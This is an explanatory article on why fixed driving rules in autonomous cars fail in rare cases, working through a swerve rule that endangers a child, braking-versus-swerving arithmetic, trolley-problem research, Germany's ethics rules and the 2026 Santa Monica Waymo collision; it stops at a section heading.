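# Why fixed driving rules fail in rare cases, such as a child in an autonomous car's swerve path

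## What is a driving rule, and what counts as an edge case?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. This driving consists of steering, accelerating, slowing down and signalling, according to UN News's (2026) summary of a new international regulation on ADS. The best-known vehicles with an ADS are robotaxis, which carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

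How a robotaxi behaves at any moment depends largely on decisions engineers made weeks or years earlier, when they wrote rules, ranked them, or adjusted numbers and training data until the car drove acceptably in tests. This works for the situations they had in mind, but it can fail when several rules apply together or when something happens that nobody foresaw. For example, a car might follow its obstacle rule by steering around a crate that has fallen off a truck, and enter a lane where a child is standing.

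### One moment of driving

A few seconds earlier, the same car is traveling at 25 miles per hour on a two-lane street, and the crate is just coming into sensor range. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, divides its driving software into five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Localization works out where the car is on the street, often using a detailed stored map. Perception turns raw sensor readings into objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, uses three kinds of sensor for this, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each one does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, while radar tracks speed and still works in heavy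 rain, fog or dust. For our street, the output might list a stationary box in the lane 40 metres ahead and a pedestrian walking on the left-hand pavement. If perception mislabels the box as a plastic bag, the later stages will plan as if it were one.

Prediction then assigns probabilities to the paths each moving object might take. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's forecasts usually reach about eight seconds ahead, and the system recalculates them every tenth of a second. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels a little over a metre between forecasts and about 90 metres in eight seconds.

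The forecasts go to the planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the car's path and speed. Driving rules mostly apply here. The planner might compare braking in the lane, moving left around the crate, or doing some of both. Control then turns the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure, and the cycle starts again.

### Rules, costs and learned policies

A driving rule consists of a stated condition, an action that is required or forbidden when the condition holds, and a rank or weight relative to other rules. For example, a car must stop before the stop line if the signal for its lane is red and it has not yet crossed the line. This rule ranks above arriving on time and below obeying a police officer who is waving traffic through. Checking even this condition takes some work, because the car's perception system has to determine which of several signals governs which lane.

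The simplest way to put such a rule into a car is to write it by hand as an if-then statement in code. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules of 34 traffic signs as code that a simulator can check automatically. These include yielding to pedestrians at a crosswalk and changing lanes to pass a stationary obstacle. They also added explicit constraints to versions of existing planners, such as hard braking before a stop line. Anyone who can read the code can see what the car will do when the condition holds.

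With a weighted cost, the engineer puts a price on bad outcomes and leaves the planner to find the cheapest path:

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speeds along it. Each c measures how much of one undesirable thing the trajectory involves, such as closeness to an obstacle, harsh braking or delay, and each w is the weight engineers gave that measure. The planner computes J for many candidate trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest J. Engineers can give running a red light such a large weight that in practice the car never does it, though the formula doesn't strictly forbid it.

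A learned policy is a function from the scene to a trajectory, with no such list of terms for an engineer to read. Training fits the function to recorded driving (imitation learning) or to rewards and penalties in simulation (reinforcement learning). The policy can learn to stop at red lights without anyone writing that rule, if the examples or rewards favour stopping strongly enough. Smirnova and colleagues note that hand-written logic is easy to interpret but extends poorly to complex or unfamiliar scenes. They describe learned planners as flexible, but say that these usually absorb traffic law only implicitly, from data in which awkward cases are scarce.

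Driving rules learned from data are fixed during a ride, just as hand-written ones are. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process in which the company retrains its driving software, tests the result in simulation and deploys it only after a safety review. The car therefore drives with whatever the last release contained, and a gap in the training data, like a missing line of code, is a decision made before the ride.

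### From state machines to mixed systems

Driverless cars once made most of their decisions using hand-written rules. In November 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its Urban Challenge for driverless cars on a former air force base in Victorville, California. Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving*, count 89 initial competitors and 11 finalists, of which Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won. The most common decision method in DARPA's competitions was the finite state machine, according to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), and the cars in second and third place, Junior and Odin, both used one. A car using this method is always in one state from a fixed list and switches to another when a written condition is met. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) rates the method as useful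 for simple systems with few manoeuvres. In a later test car, described in *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017), coming within a set distance of an intersection switched the car to a STOP state, and any error that the state machine did not handle switched it to an ERROR state, which ended automated driving. That is tolerable when there is a person in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi has nobody there to take over.

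Few current robotaxis rely only on hand-written rules or only on learning. In 2025, Waymo described a large learned model that takes input from two components. A fast component fuses the sensor data, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this checker AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not just a list of if-then statements.

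Zoox's collision checker has its own perception and algorithms and can veto a trajectory planned by the main system, a feature that The Next Web (2026) singled out as unusual. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, treats the clear parts of the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver must obey, and uses them alongside learned behaviour. Aurora's *AI alignment* describes a planner that first proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them.

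Other developers lean further towards a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. He has a rival product to sell, but Waymo's reason is sensible: in a pure end-to-end system, it is hard to tell how the software reached a decision. Nearly everything public about these designs comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) likened Zoox's publication of its safety method to showing one's work on a maths problem, which is welcome but is not the same as having outsiders check the method.

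### The operational design domain

Each developer limits its ADS to an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it designed the system. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* describes one system that works only in slow traffic on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and another that works only in daylight inside a mapped-out area, at up to 25 miles per hour.

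Such a limit helps only if the car can detect when it has been crossed. The University of York's guidance is therefore that the vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition. A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state an ADS is meant to reach when it cannot safely continue.

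An ODD rules out whole categories of driving conditions, such as snow or motorway speeds, but does much less to exclude particular events. A fallen crate and a child in the road are both possible on a dry afternoon at 25 miles per hour, which is within the second of Standardland's examples.

### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, for which the system's rules or training give a wrong answer. Usage varies. Tech Brew (2026) quotes a specialist who describes edge cases as odd or unique examples, unlikely in regular driving, that the system must still manage safely. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. Ice cream trucks in winter would qualify, and so would high-visibility vests if the developer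 had avoided construction zones while collecting data.

Koopman's definition has a practical advantage because it stops a company from excusing a failure by calling the situation unusual. But he also holds that any mistake by the car is by definition an edge case, unless an equipment defect caused it. Used that broadly, the term no longer distinguishes a strange situation from a badly trained system. Rarity is worth keeping in the definition, as long as nobody uses it to excuse a failure.

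The long tail is the very large number of situation types that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 types of odd situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet would then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they would meet hundreds of odd situations a week. But in their first 200 million miles, they would have met any particular type only about twice, which is too few examples to learn much from.

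Safety statistics can also miss rare cases. Zoox's main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death, but the company accepts that this is not enough for rare collision-avoidance scenarios, some of which barely affect the estimate. It therefore tests these scenarios separately in simulation and requires the robotaxi to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. Many of the tests involve pedestrians and other people outside vehicles.

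### Why a rule is narrow

A driving rule is written for the situation its author had in mind and gives no guidance on others. For example, a rule for stop signs might be to stop at the line, wait until the way is clear, and then go. Its author was presumably picturing a sign on a fixed post. Koopman contrasts two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post, and the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the second, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The rule gives the right answer in the first scene, but in the second, a car following it would drive into the roadworks as soon as the way looked clear.

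An engineer who thinks of the worker can add an exception, but that exception will also have a narrow condition, such as whether the worker is directing this lane or has let the sign drop to his side. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) partly attribute the brittleness of rule-based planners on open roads to the growing complexity of rules and exceptions. Traffic law is an incomplete guide too. Aurora points out that the code doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in.

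### Three kinds of failure

A fixed rule can produce a bad result for different reasons, and the example of the crate and the child can illustrate each one.

**The condition was misperceived.** The planner had a suitable rule, but the perception system gave it wrong information. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained on rain or construction zones. If the child in the next lane is wearing a yellow raincoat and the system does not detect a person, the planner will not apply a rule about people, however highly that rule is ranked.

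The car correctly identified the crate and the child, but two of its rules conflicted. One required it to leave its lane and the other forbade it to drive towards a person, and at its current speed it could not obey both. The outcome depended on whether the engineers had settled such conflicts with weighted penalties or with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

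**No rule fitted.** None of the rules addressed what mattered, even though the facts were right and the rules did not clash. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire where the lanes past it are physically clear. A planner that checks only for free space would drive by, when it would be better to turn around or take another route. Yu and colleagues use the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but a rule about obstacles covers only the ball. The equivalent in the swerve case is a next lane that is empty when the car commits to it, while a child is still hidden behind a parked van.

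Real incidents do not always fit into one category. In Koopman's construction scene, the software may label the person, the pole and the stop sign correctly and still misinterpret the scene. Whether that counts as misperception or a missing rule depends on whether the system had a category for hand-held signs. Yu and colleagues warn that in long-tail scenes weak reasoning can amplify perception errors and rule conflicts, so one crash may involve more than one kind of failure. The distinction still matters when repairing the system, because training on more pictures of children in raincoats won't fix a planner that detected the child but ranked the crate higher.

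## What happens when a child is in the path the car would swerve into?

An engineer thinking about debris on a fast road might write this rule:

```
IF   an obstacle is ahead in this lane
AND  the car cannot stop before reaching it
AND  no vehicle is in the next lane
THEN swerve into the next lane
```

The rule is reasonable for the situation its author had in mind, where the main danger in leaving the lane is hitting another car. But if a child is standing in the next lane, all three conditions still hold because a child is not a vehicle, and the car swerves exactly as it would into an empty lane. The perception system may have detected the child and passed the correct position to the planner, but the rule doesn't use that information.

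### A ladder at 80 km/h

At 25 miles per hour, with a crate 40 metres ahead, a car can stop in time. The rule only matters at higher speeds or shorter distances, so suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) when its sensors detect a fallen ladder 30 metres ahead. The arithmetic below assumes a dry, level road and constant rates of braking and turning, and it ignores the length of the car.

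The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which it covers 6.7 metres. That leaves 23.3 metres for braking. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², its speed v at the ladder is given by

v² = 22.2² − 2 × 7 × 23.3 ≈ 167

so v is 12.9 metres per second, and the car hits the ladder at about 46.5 km/h. It would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

To swerve, the car has to move 2 metres sideways, which takes √(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.89 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². If its speed doesn't change, the car travels 19.9 metres in that time, or about 26.5 metres including the delay, so it clears the ladder with 3.5 metres to spare.

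If a child is in the next lane, 35 metres from where the car first detected the ladder, the car has 8.5 metres left in which to slow down, and it can't use all of its tyres' grip for braking. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, describes grip as a limited supply that braking and turning share. If together they need more grip than is available, the tyres start to slide, and sliding tyres grip less well than rolling ones.

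Suppose the tyres can provide at most 8 m/s² of combined braking and steering. The car is still moving sideways at about 4.5 metres per second and has to steer back at 5 m/s² to straighten up. Because braking and steering forces act at right angles, it can brake at no more than √(8² − 5²) ≈ 6.2 m/s². Over 8.5 metres, that only slows the car from 80 to about 71 km/h before it hits the child.

A car that braked at 6.2 m/s² throughout the swerve would still clear the ladder and would hit the child more slowly, at about 43 km/h. The rule only requires a swerve, so whoever implements it decides how hard to brake, and that choice changes the impact speed by 28 km/h. But even then, the car would hit a child it would have missed by braking in its lane.

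Davnall quotes a study by Rosén and Sander in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. Hitting the ladder is much less dangerous. Davnall also cites a 3% risk of death for a driver in a frontal crash that changes the car's speed by 30 mph, which is close to the speed at which our car reaches the ladder. A ladder is far too light to slow a car that much, although it could still come through the windscreen.

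### When braking needs less road than swerving

After the delay, braking to a stop takes v²/(2 × 7) metres, and moving 2 metres sideways takes 0.89v metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. The two are equal when

v = 2 × 7 × 0.894 ≈ 12.5 metres per second, or about 45 km/h.

| Speed | Distance to brake to a stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
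|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 7.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 8.8 m | 9.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 19.8 m | 14.9 m |
| 80 km/h | 35.3 m | 19.9 m |

On these assumptions, the swerve rule doesn't help below about 45 km/h, because any obstacle too close to stop for is also too close to steer around. At 80 km/h, it helps only if the obstacle first appears between about 26.5 and 42 metres ahead.

The crossover speed falls to about 32 km/h if the car needs to move only 1 metre sideways. It also falls to about 32 km/h on a slippery road that halves both the braking and the sideways acceleration, although a sharp swerve is harder to control there.

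### Repairing the rule

The obvious fix is to change "no vehicle" to "no vehicle or person". The engineer then has to specify how much of the next lane must be empty. Checking only the stretch beside the ladder would miss the child, who is 5 metres further on. A car that steers first and then brakes needs about 62 metres to stop after detection, so the check should cover at least that distance. The rule also needs an ELSE branch for when the next lane is occupied, and the natural choice is to brake without changing lanes.

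Checking that the lane is clear before swerving works for a child the sensors can detect. Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller, and better software can only partly make up for that. The sensors can't detect a child behind a parked van at all, so the lane passes the check.

A second repair is to treat any hidden area beside the swerve path as if someone might be in it. This has some legal support. In the United States, a driver can sometimes justify breaking a traffic rule by showing that it was necessary to prevent a greater harm. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that if a car changes lanes into an area it can't see, nobody can reasonably determine the harm it might cause, so the move may count as negligent instead of necessary. The drawback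 is that the car will rarely swerve on streets with parked cars and shop doorways. This matters little at 40 km/h, where swerving gained nothing, but matters more on a faster road.

The rule still assumes that people stay where they are. In our example the car takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the child's position, and a child running at 3 metres per second could cover almost 5 metres in that time. So a third repair is to exclude anyone who could reach the path before the car has passed:

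```
IF   an obstacle is ahead in this lane
AND  the car cannot stop before reaching it
AND  the next lane is visibly clear for the whole manoeuvre
AND  nobody, seen or hidden, could enter the path in time
THEN swerve while braking
ELSE brake in this lane
```

The planner can repeat these checks many times a second, but it can't undo a swerve. Suppose a child starts running when the car is halfway through its sideways move. The car is 13 metres from the ladder and, if it has been steering without braking, still doing 80 km/h. Even if it could straighten instantly and brake at 7 m/s², it would hit the ladder at about 63 km/h instead of 46.5.

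Swerving can also cause people to move into the car's new path. Davnall imagines a group of schoolchildren who have run into the road. If the car swerves towards the pavement, they may jump back onto it, in front of the car. A forecast of their movements that assumed the car would stay in its lane would then be wrong.

The condition "could enter the path" also needs a probability threshold. Taken literally, it would rule out a swerve whenever anyone was within 5 metres, however unlikely they were to run. If the engineer sets the threshold at, say, one in a thousand, the car will sometimes swerve towards someone who does run. The ELSE branch can also cause harm, because if the obstacle is a person who has fallen, the car will brake in its lane and hit them at 46.5 km/h.

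### Is this a trolley problem?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it. According to Hölzer, about 90% of participants in one study thought flipping a switch to divert the trolley was permissible, while about 10% approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Philosophers have spent decades trying to explain the difference. Thomson eventually abandoned the view that diverting the trolley is permissible.

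Almost nobody thinks a car should hit a child to avoid a ladder, so this case isn't a trolley problem. The rule fails because it doesn't account for the child. The case would be closer to a trolley problem if there were a person in each lane and the car couldn't miss both.

The largest study of such cases is by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. They launched a website in 2016 that showed visitors a driverless car about to crash, typically because its brakes had failed. The visitor chose between two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each outcome spared a group of one to five characters and killed another group. The scenarios varied nine factors:

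- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and two focused on each of six factors: species, number, gender, age, fitness and status. The software varied the other three factors across all the dilemmas.

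The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for a young character than for an old one. The preference for staying on course was weak.

The researchers also grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America.

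The participants had chosen to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants. The format may have been a bigger problem than the sample, because visitors had to favour one side. Hölzer discusses a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that also let people say the car should treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who wanted to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

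In a recent book, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in this study still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary material gives these figures the other way round. If he is right, even the preference for saving more people, which they present as one of their main findings, depends heavily on the options offered.

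### The German commission's rules

Germany's transport minister had asked for expert guidance before the Moral Machine results were published. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by the former constitutional court judge Udo Di Fabio, produced 20 rules. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise.

Rule 7 settles the case of the ladder. When harm is unavoidable, the system must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that such a general rule could go wrong, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and would usually reduce harm the most.

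Under Rule 8, a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a commission member, which a car should hit if it had to hit either a child or an older person. He replied that it should not decide by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the preference they found for the young, and predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

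The commission was less certain about whether the number of victims should matter. In Rule 9, it forbids offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. It accepts this argument only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally.

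That condition is hard for a swerve rule to meet, because someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a driverless car could bear more of the risk from swerving and receive less of the benefit. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

Rule 9 also forbids people involved in creating the risks of travel from sacrificing people who are not. This protects a child beside the road from a car that would swerve to save its passengers. Germany has since passed a law that also addresses unavoidable harm.

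### Uncertain risks instead of known victims

Many researchers think the trolley problem is the wrong model for a driverless car. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists the usual criticisms: it offers a false choice between two options, fixes the outcomes in advance, assumes perfect knowledge and rests on an unrealistic premise. A real car may be unable to determine whether the shape beside the road is a child, whether the child will move, or whether a collision would be fatal. Awad and colleagues concede that their scenarios, in which every character was identified and every death predicted with certainty, were technologically unrealistic. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or always count the people in front of them.

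An alternative is to compare risks. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues that every manoeuvre, even in ordinary traffic, redistributes risk among road users, and that the risk depends on how likely a collision is and how severe it would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting the ladder has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone in the car. Hitting a child at 71 km/h has a 50% chance of killing the child. If p is the probability that a child is in the swerve path, the risk of a death from swerving is at least 0.5p, so swerving is worse whenever p is greater than 0.2%. A perception system that is 99% sure the lane is empty is not nearly sure enough to justify swerving.

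Researchers have built planners that make such comparisons. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) used simulations to compare a planner that distributes risk fairly with a selfish planner and a standard one. It found that explicitly considering risk reduced it for all groups of road users, but the simulations produced too few accidents to provide much data on actual harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also examines how taking other people's risk into account affects travel efficiency, since a car could minimize risk by hardly moving.

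Davnall draws a much stronger conclusion from the uncertainty. If a lone car will hit something whether or not it swerves, and neither object is another vehicle on the road, the car should brake in a straight line. This reduces the speed of impact, is predictable for people nearby, and makes a skid or spin less likely. A spinning car may hit something side-on, and Davnall cites a 25% risk of death for drivers in side impacts with a 30 mph change of speed, compared with 3% in frontal impacts.

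This is a good argument against swerving towards anyone. I don't think it works as well when the next lane is clearly empty, though Davnall extends it to that case.

A car travelling at 80 km/h that detects a person 30 metres ahead will hit them at 46.5 km/h if it only brakes, but will miss them if it swerves at 5 m/s², well within a grip limit of 8 m/s². Davnall replies that the car would have to be sure about the grip, the verge and the pedestrian's next move. That objection depends on what the car's sensors can detect, so it will hold less well on some roads than on others.

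Members of the public also seem to favour staying in the lane when outcomes are uncertain. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve* describes an experiment by Björn Meder and colleagues in which participants, given different probabilities of hitting someone, generally preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake rather than swerve.

Trolley cases are still useful. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring them, including the argument that they will never happen. Awad and colleagues say that society has to agree on an answer however rare the cases are. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the methods of the trolley debate to argue that cars should not swerve in a dilemma if this would put other people at risk, even if one should divert the trolley. A thought experiment can therefore help clarify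 a principle even if it doesn't supply the rule that goes into the car.

### Duties of care in exceptional driving

One way to choose a rule is to minimise total harm. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) uses the term "crash-optimization algorithm" for the method by which a car determines who or what to hit, and expects society to want cars that minimise harm. D'Amato and colleagues reject this approach, partly because of an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin: a car that minimised harm might aim for a cyclist with a helmet over one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive.

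They start instead from the duty of care that a driver owes each road user under existing American law. They call a situation exceptional when that duty conflicts with the traffic code, or when duties to different people conflict. Their first principle is that the car may not resolve a conflict with one person by breaching its duty to another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and following the rule would cause greater harm. Otherwise it obeys the traffic code, using judgement where the code calls for it.

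Courts already allow some swerving. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas case in which the court said a driver may prudently leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. Under a California case, ordinary care can require swerving as well as braking, if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

To turn the principles into code, they draw three boundaries around the car. The outermost marks where other road users may force it into uncomfortable manoeuvres. Inside that is the duty of care envelope, the minimum acceptable distance from another road user or object, which can vary with speed, weather and the type of road user. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is the surface of the car plus any margin for sensor error. When the planner predicts that something will cross the innermost boundary, it works through these options in order:

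1. Avoid the collision, keep everyone outside the duty of care envelope and obey the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, allow the hazard itself inside the envelope, but nobody else, and still obey the code.
3. If that fails too, break the code to avoid the collision, provided that nobody else enters the envelope and the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
4. If no such path exists, brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce the impact, still keeping everyone else outside the envelope.

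The car can swerve around the ladder if the next lane is empty, even if that means crossing a line it would normally have to respect. If the child is in that lane, swerving would bring someone new into the conflict, so the car brakes and hits the ladder. The engineer doesn't need a special exception for children because the test covers every road user who was not part of the original conflict.

The method gives a more disturbing result in one of the paper's examples, where a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The car must stay in its lane and brake, even if it hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome, but the crash doesn't involve anyone new, and no engineer has to compare the value of two lives.

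But their test counts any collision as harm, however minor, so it could bar a car from lightly scraping another vehicle to save a pedestrian's life. The general version of the rule also keeps new objects, not just people, outside the envelope. Taken literally, it would stop a car from hitting an empty parked vehicle to avoid a child, whereas the German commission's Rule 7 would require the car to accept the damage. Treating property separately would fix this case but would add another exception.

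The size of the envelope is also hard to choose. D'Amato and colleagues warn that the car may lose ways of avoiding a crash if the envelope is too large, and may pass dangerously close to someone if it is too small. They base the envelope on how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, a standard that is hard to apply to a frightened child. If the swerve would pass 1.5 metres from a child on the kerb, a 1-metre envelope would allow it and a 2-metre envelope would forbid it, but the developer has to choose the size before knowing whether that child will stand still.

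## Should the car have slowed down before the child appeared?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl who ran out from behind a stopped SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. The robotaxi didn't swerve, but like a car that checks the next lane and finds it clear, it couldn't detect a child hidden from its sensors. It could only have prepared for her by driving more slowly before she came into view.

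### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents. According to the report, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, on Pearl Street. It was about 8:30 a.m., the weather was clear and the road was dry. The empty car turned left onto 24th Street and drove north.

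Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the side away from the robotaxi. She moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind the fourth vehicle, a Chevrolet Suburban, which stood between her and the approaching robotaxi.

The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit the child near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and a Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911. The fire department checked her and let her go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

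That spot was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. The NTSB doesn't say how fast the robotaxi left the slower zone. If it left at exactly 15 mph, gentle acceleration could have brought it to 17 mph before it had to brake, so the published speed doesn't show that it broke either limit. The speed also doesn't show that the planner was keeping the speed low as a precaution, because the car had turned a corner only a few car lengths back and may still have been speeding up.

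The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB says the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. Its account is probably more accurate because it is later and draws on video from the school and the car. A double-parked car is a stronger warning that someone may be getting out, but a queue outside a school at drop-off time is also a warning.

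Santa Monica police said the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect who is legally at fault, but it doesn't determine how fast the car should have been going, because children often cross in the wrong place.

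### Where the investigations stand

NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

NHTSA asked Waymo, among other things, how the company maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions, but the spaces for the answers are blank.

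Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. No outcome had been announced by 9 November 2026, when Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported on a newer federal investigation of the company. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. It expected a detailed report on its parallel investigation of Waymo and school buses in Austin to take one to two years, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. A similar schedule would put the Santa Monica report in 2027 or early 2028.

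### How a reference driver model works

Within days, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) also gives a figure of 6 mph, but it is a copy of a report that Waymo filed, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. The same report lists the car as within its operational design domain.

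The 14 mph comes from a reference driver model, which calculates what an attentive human would have done in the same conflict so that the ADS can be compared with it. Waymo doesn't name the model, but it has published one that fits the description. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls the published model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict.

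Waymo's tests start with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light. The model responds after a delay based on data from human drivers. It then simulates what would happen if the driver only braked, swerved left or swerved right, and keeps the best of the three results. Waymo runs its software through the same scenarios and compares the collisions and the risk of serious injury. The software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every one.

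This standard is demanding in some ways, because every real driver looks away from the road at times and has to pick a direction without knowing which will turn out best. When Waymo's researchers put the model in the role of the responding driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on simplifying assumptions and sometimes on expert judgement.

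Waymo hasn't published the inputs for Santa Monica, but a rough calculation shows that the claim requires only a small difference in reaction time. Suppose both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at a constant 7 m/s², the figure used for the ladder. The Waymo needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which at 17 mph is a delay of 0.3 seconds. A computer plausibly reacts that much faster than an attentive person. The benefit is large, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

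However, the comparison presumably starts the human at the same speed as the robotaxi, so it can't show whether an attentive human would have been driving at 17 mph at that point.

### Koopman's objection

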